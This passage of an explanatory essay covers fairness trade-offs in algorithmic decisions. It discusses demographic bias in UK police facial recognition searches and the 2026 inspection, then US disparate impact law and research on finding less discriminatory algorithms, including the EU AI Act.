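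Rates in the real database will differ from those in the test. The people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are on file, and the National Physical Laboratory points out that their risk also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, their shares became 9% and 29%. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests and white men for 69%, so Black women still appeared as false candidates far more often than their share of searches would explain.

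That calculation assumed the balanced gallery. If the makeup of the national database also follows arrests, it has over 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test gallery but only about six times as many of Black women. Searches for white men would then produce many more false matches than in the test, and the ratio between the groups would shrink. But each time the police searched for a Black woman, the risk of a false match to any other Black woman on file would stay about the same.

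### The 2026 inspection and the replacement software

The case for the lower threshold depends heavily on officers catching the software's mistakes, but even careful checking may leave the disparity in place. If officers reject 90% of false matches in every group, false match rates of 9.9% and 0.1% fall to 0.99% and 0.01%. There are far fewer errors, but the ratio between the two rates is still 99 to 1.

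The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine police use of these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, they found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some hadn't made enough further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match.

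CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, adds that police don't always log their use of the system. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because the records are incomplete. A count of wrongful arrests also leaves out people whom the police questioned and released. CaraComp reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That share was 56% before the 2024 order.

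The argument over thresholds was also limited to an old version of Cognitec's software. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. A second Home Office document, *Summary* (2025), describes settings at which the new software combines high accuracy with no significant variation between demographic groups. If that holds on real police images, the new software may dominate the old, and most of the conflict between finding suspects and treating groups equally would disappear.

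The government originally expected the replacement to be working in 2026, but in November the Home Office said that forces could introduce it from 2027. It also called the software "without bias", which goes further than the test result, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the old software's differences in false positives too small to be significant, although the measured rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

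The government also plans to require independent bias tests and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The announcement sets no maximum gap between groups. The Home Office summary treats changes to the new software's settings as operational policy for the police, so the police would keep choosing the point on the frontier.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

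US discrimination law allows such a choice to be challenged under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a practice illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. A company can defend the practice as a business necessity, but this defence fails if the plaintiff can produce an alternative that serves the company's goal equally well with less disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how this test applies to predictive models.

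If accuracy is the business goal, the plaintiff has to show that the company's model is dominated. Any model on the frontier passes this step, so the doctrine doesn't set how much weight the gap should get. For example, if the company uses C1, C2 doesn't qualify as an alternative because its total error is one point higher. If the company served equal numbers of people from each group, C2 would be better on both measures and would qualify.

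The comparison is harder in court than on a plot because there may be no fresh data. As Laufer and colleagues point out, a plaintiff who has seen the data can almost always construct a model that looks better on it. For example, a rule could approve exactly those people in the company's old records who repaid, and approve everyone who applied later. It would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no gap in approval rates among the later applicants, but it would be useless for lending. There is no clear boundary between that rule and a large neural network that has memorized its training examples.

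Their definition therefore uses projected performance. A model is a less discriminatory algorithm if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate as the original on future cases and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to consider how complex the alternative is, because complex models are more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

The court would also have to decide which data count. Suppose two models looked identical during development, the company picked one, and data from later applicants showed that the other had a smaller gap. That would justify switching models, but not blaming the company for its original choice. Laufer and colleagues favour using only the earlier data to judge past conduct. The later data should also count when the aim is to prevent future discrimination.

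### How hard it is to find an alternative

A company might argue that no alternative can exist, because groups with different base rates force a trade-off between accuracy and parity. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates over everyone and λ is the weight on false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, an alternative with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever the current model's U is no higher than

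U\* = 1 − min(n₁ / n₊, λn₂ / n₋) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people whose true outcomes are yes and no, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the base rates. The formula comes from starting with perfect predictions and closing the gap with deliberate mistakes. These are either rejecting good applicants in group 1 or accepting bad ones in group 2, whichever adds less error.

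Of the lender's 200 applicants, 108 would repay and 92 would not. Setting λ to 92/108 makes U equivalent to accuracy, and U\* corresponds to a total error of 6%. The lender's error is 27%, so some rule with equal approval rates must do at least as well. However, the proof constructs that rule using knowledge of who will repay. With the lender's actual scores, the lowest error at parity was 30%. The theorem refutes the claim that arithmetic makes a gap unavoidable, but as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that a usable alternative is available or easy to find.

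The company could also argue that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a better alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Their proof uses the puzzle of finding numbers on a list that add up to a given total, which is hard because the total must be exact. A company with full information could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible gap, so the defence fails if courts ignore tiny improvements.

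Laufer and colleagues used a simple search to reduce the gap between groups on the Adult census data. They drew new random samples from the training data, trained a random forest on each, and picked the model with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data. They repeated this with between 2 and 100 models. As they trained more models, the chosen model's gap on fresh test data shrank on average and its usefulness did not fall, even though the search became less likely to pick the best model in the set. They saw such improvements only in some cases, so the result supports asking companies to search but doesn't guarantee that they will find a better model.

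### How much accuracy a company must give up

A strict reading of "equally accurate" would let a company reject a less discriminatory alternative over a difference in accuracy too small to affect its business. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the fairness of lending by Upstart, an online lender, under an agreement with two advocacy groups. Relman Colfax and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a less discriminatory model, and they had not resolved this when the monitorship ended in 2024.

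The plot can make such a dispute more concrete but can't resolve it. If the two models' accuracies differ by less than their sampling error, the company has little evidence that the alternative is less accurate. If the loss of accuracy is real but small, the parties need to convert it into additional defaults or lost profit and compare that with the number of people who would gain a loan. Before they see the candidate models, they should agree on how much accuracy they would give up, since otherwise each side can pick the margin that produces the answer it wants.

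### Legal limits on the choice

The most accurate way to reach a given gap may be illegal. The optimal rules from Zeng and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, but US law prohibits disparate treatment, which includes explicitly using a protected characteristic to make decisions. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has specifically forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

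Such a ban can make part of the frontier unattainable. For the lender with 200 applicants, closing the gap completely results in an error of 46% with a common threshold and 30% with separate thresholds. A lender that can't use separate thresholds therefore has more reason to try different models and inputs.

Federal support for disparate impact claims has weakened since Laufer and colleagues wrote. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate impact liability. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main statute on lending discrimination, doesn't authorize such claims. However, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

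The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups and no rule for how much extra error is acceptable to reduce it, so a provider that meets its requirements still has to choose a point on the frontier and give reasons for it.
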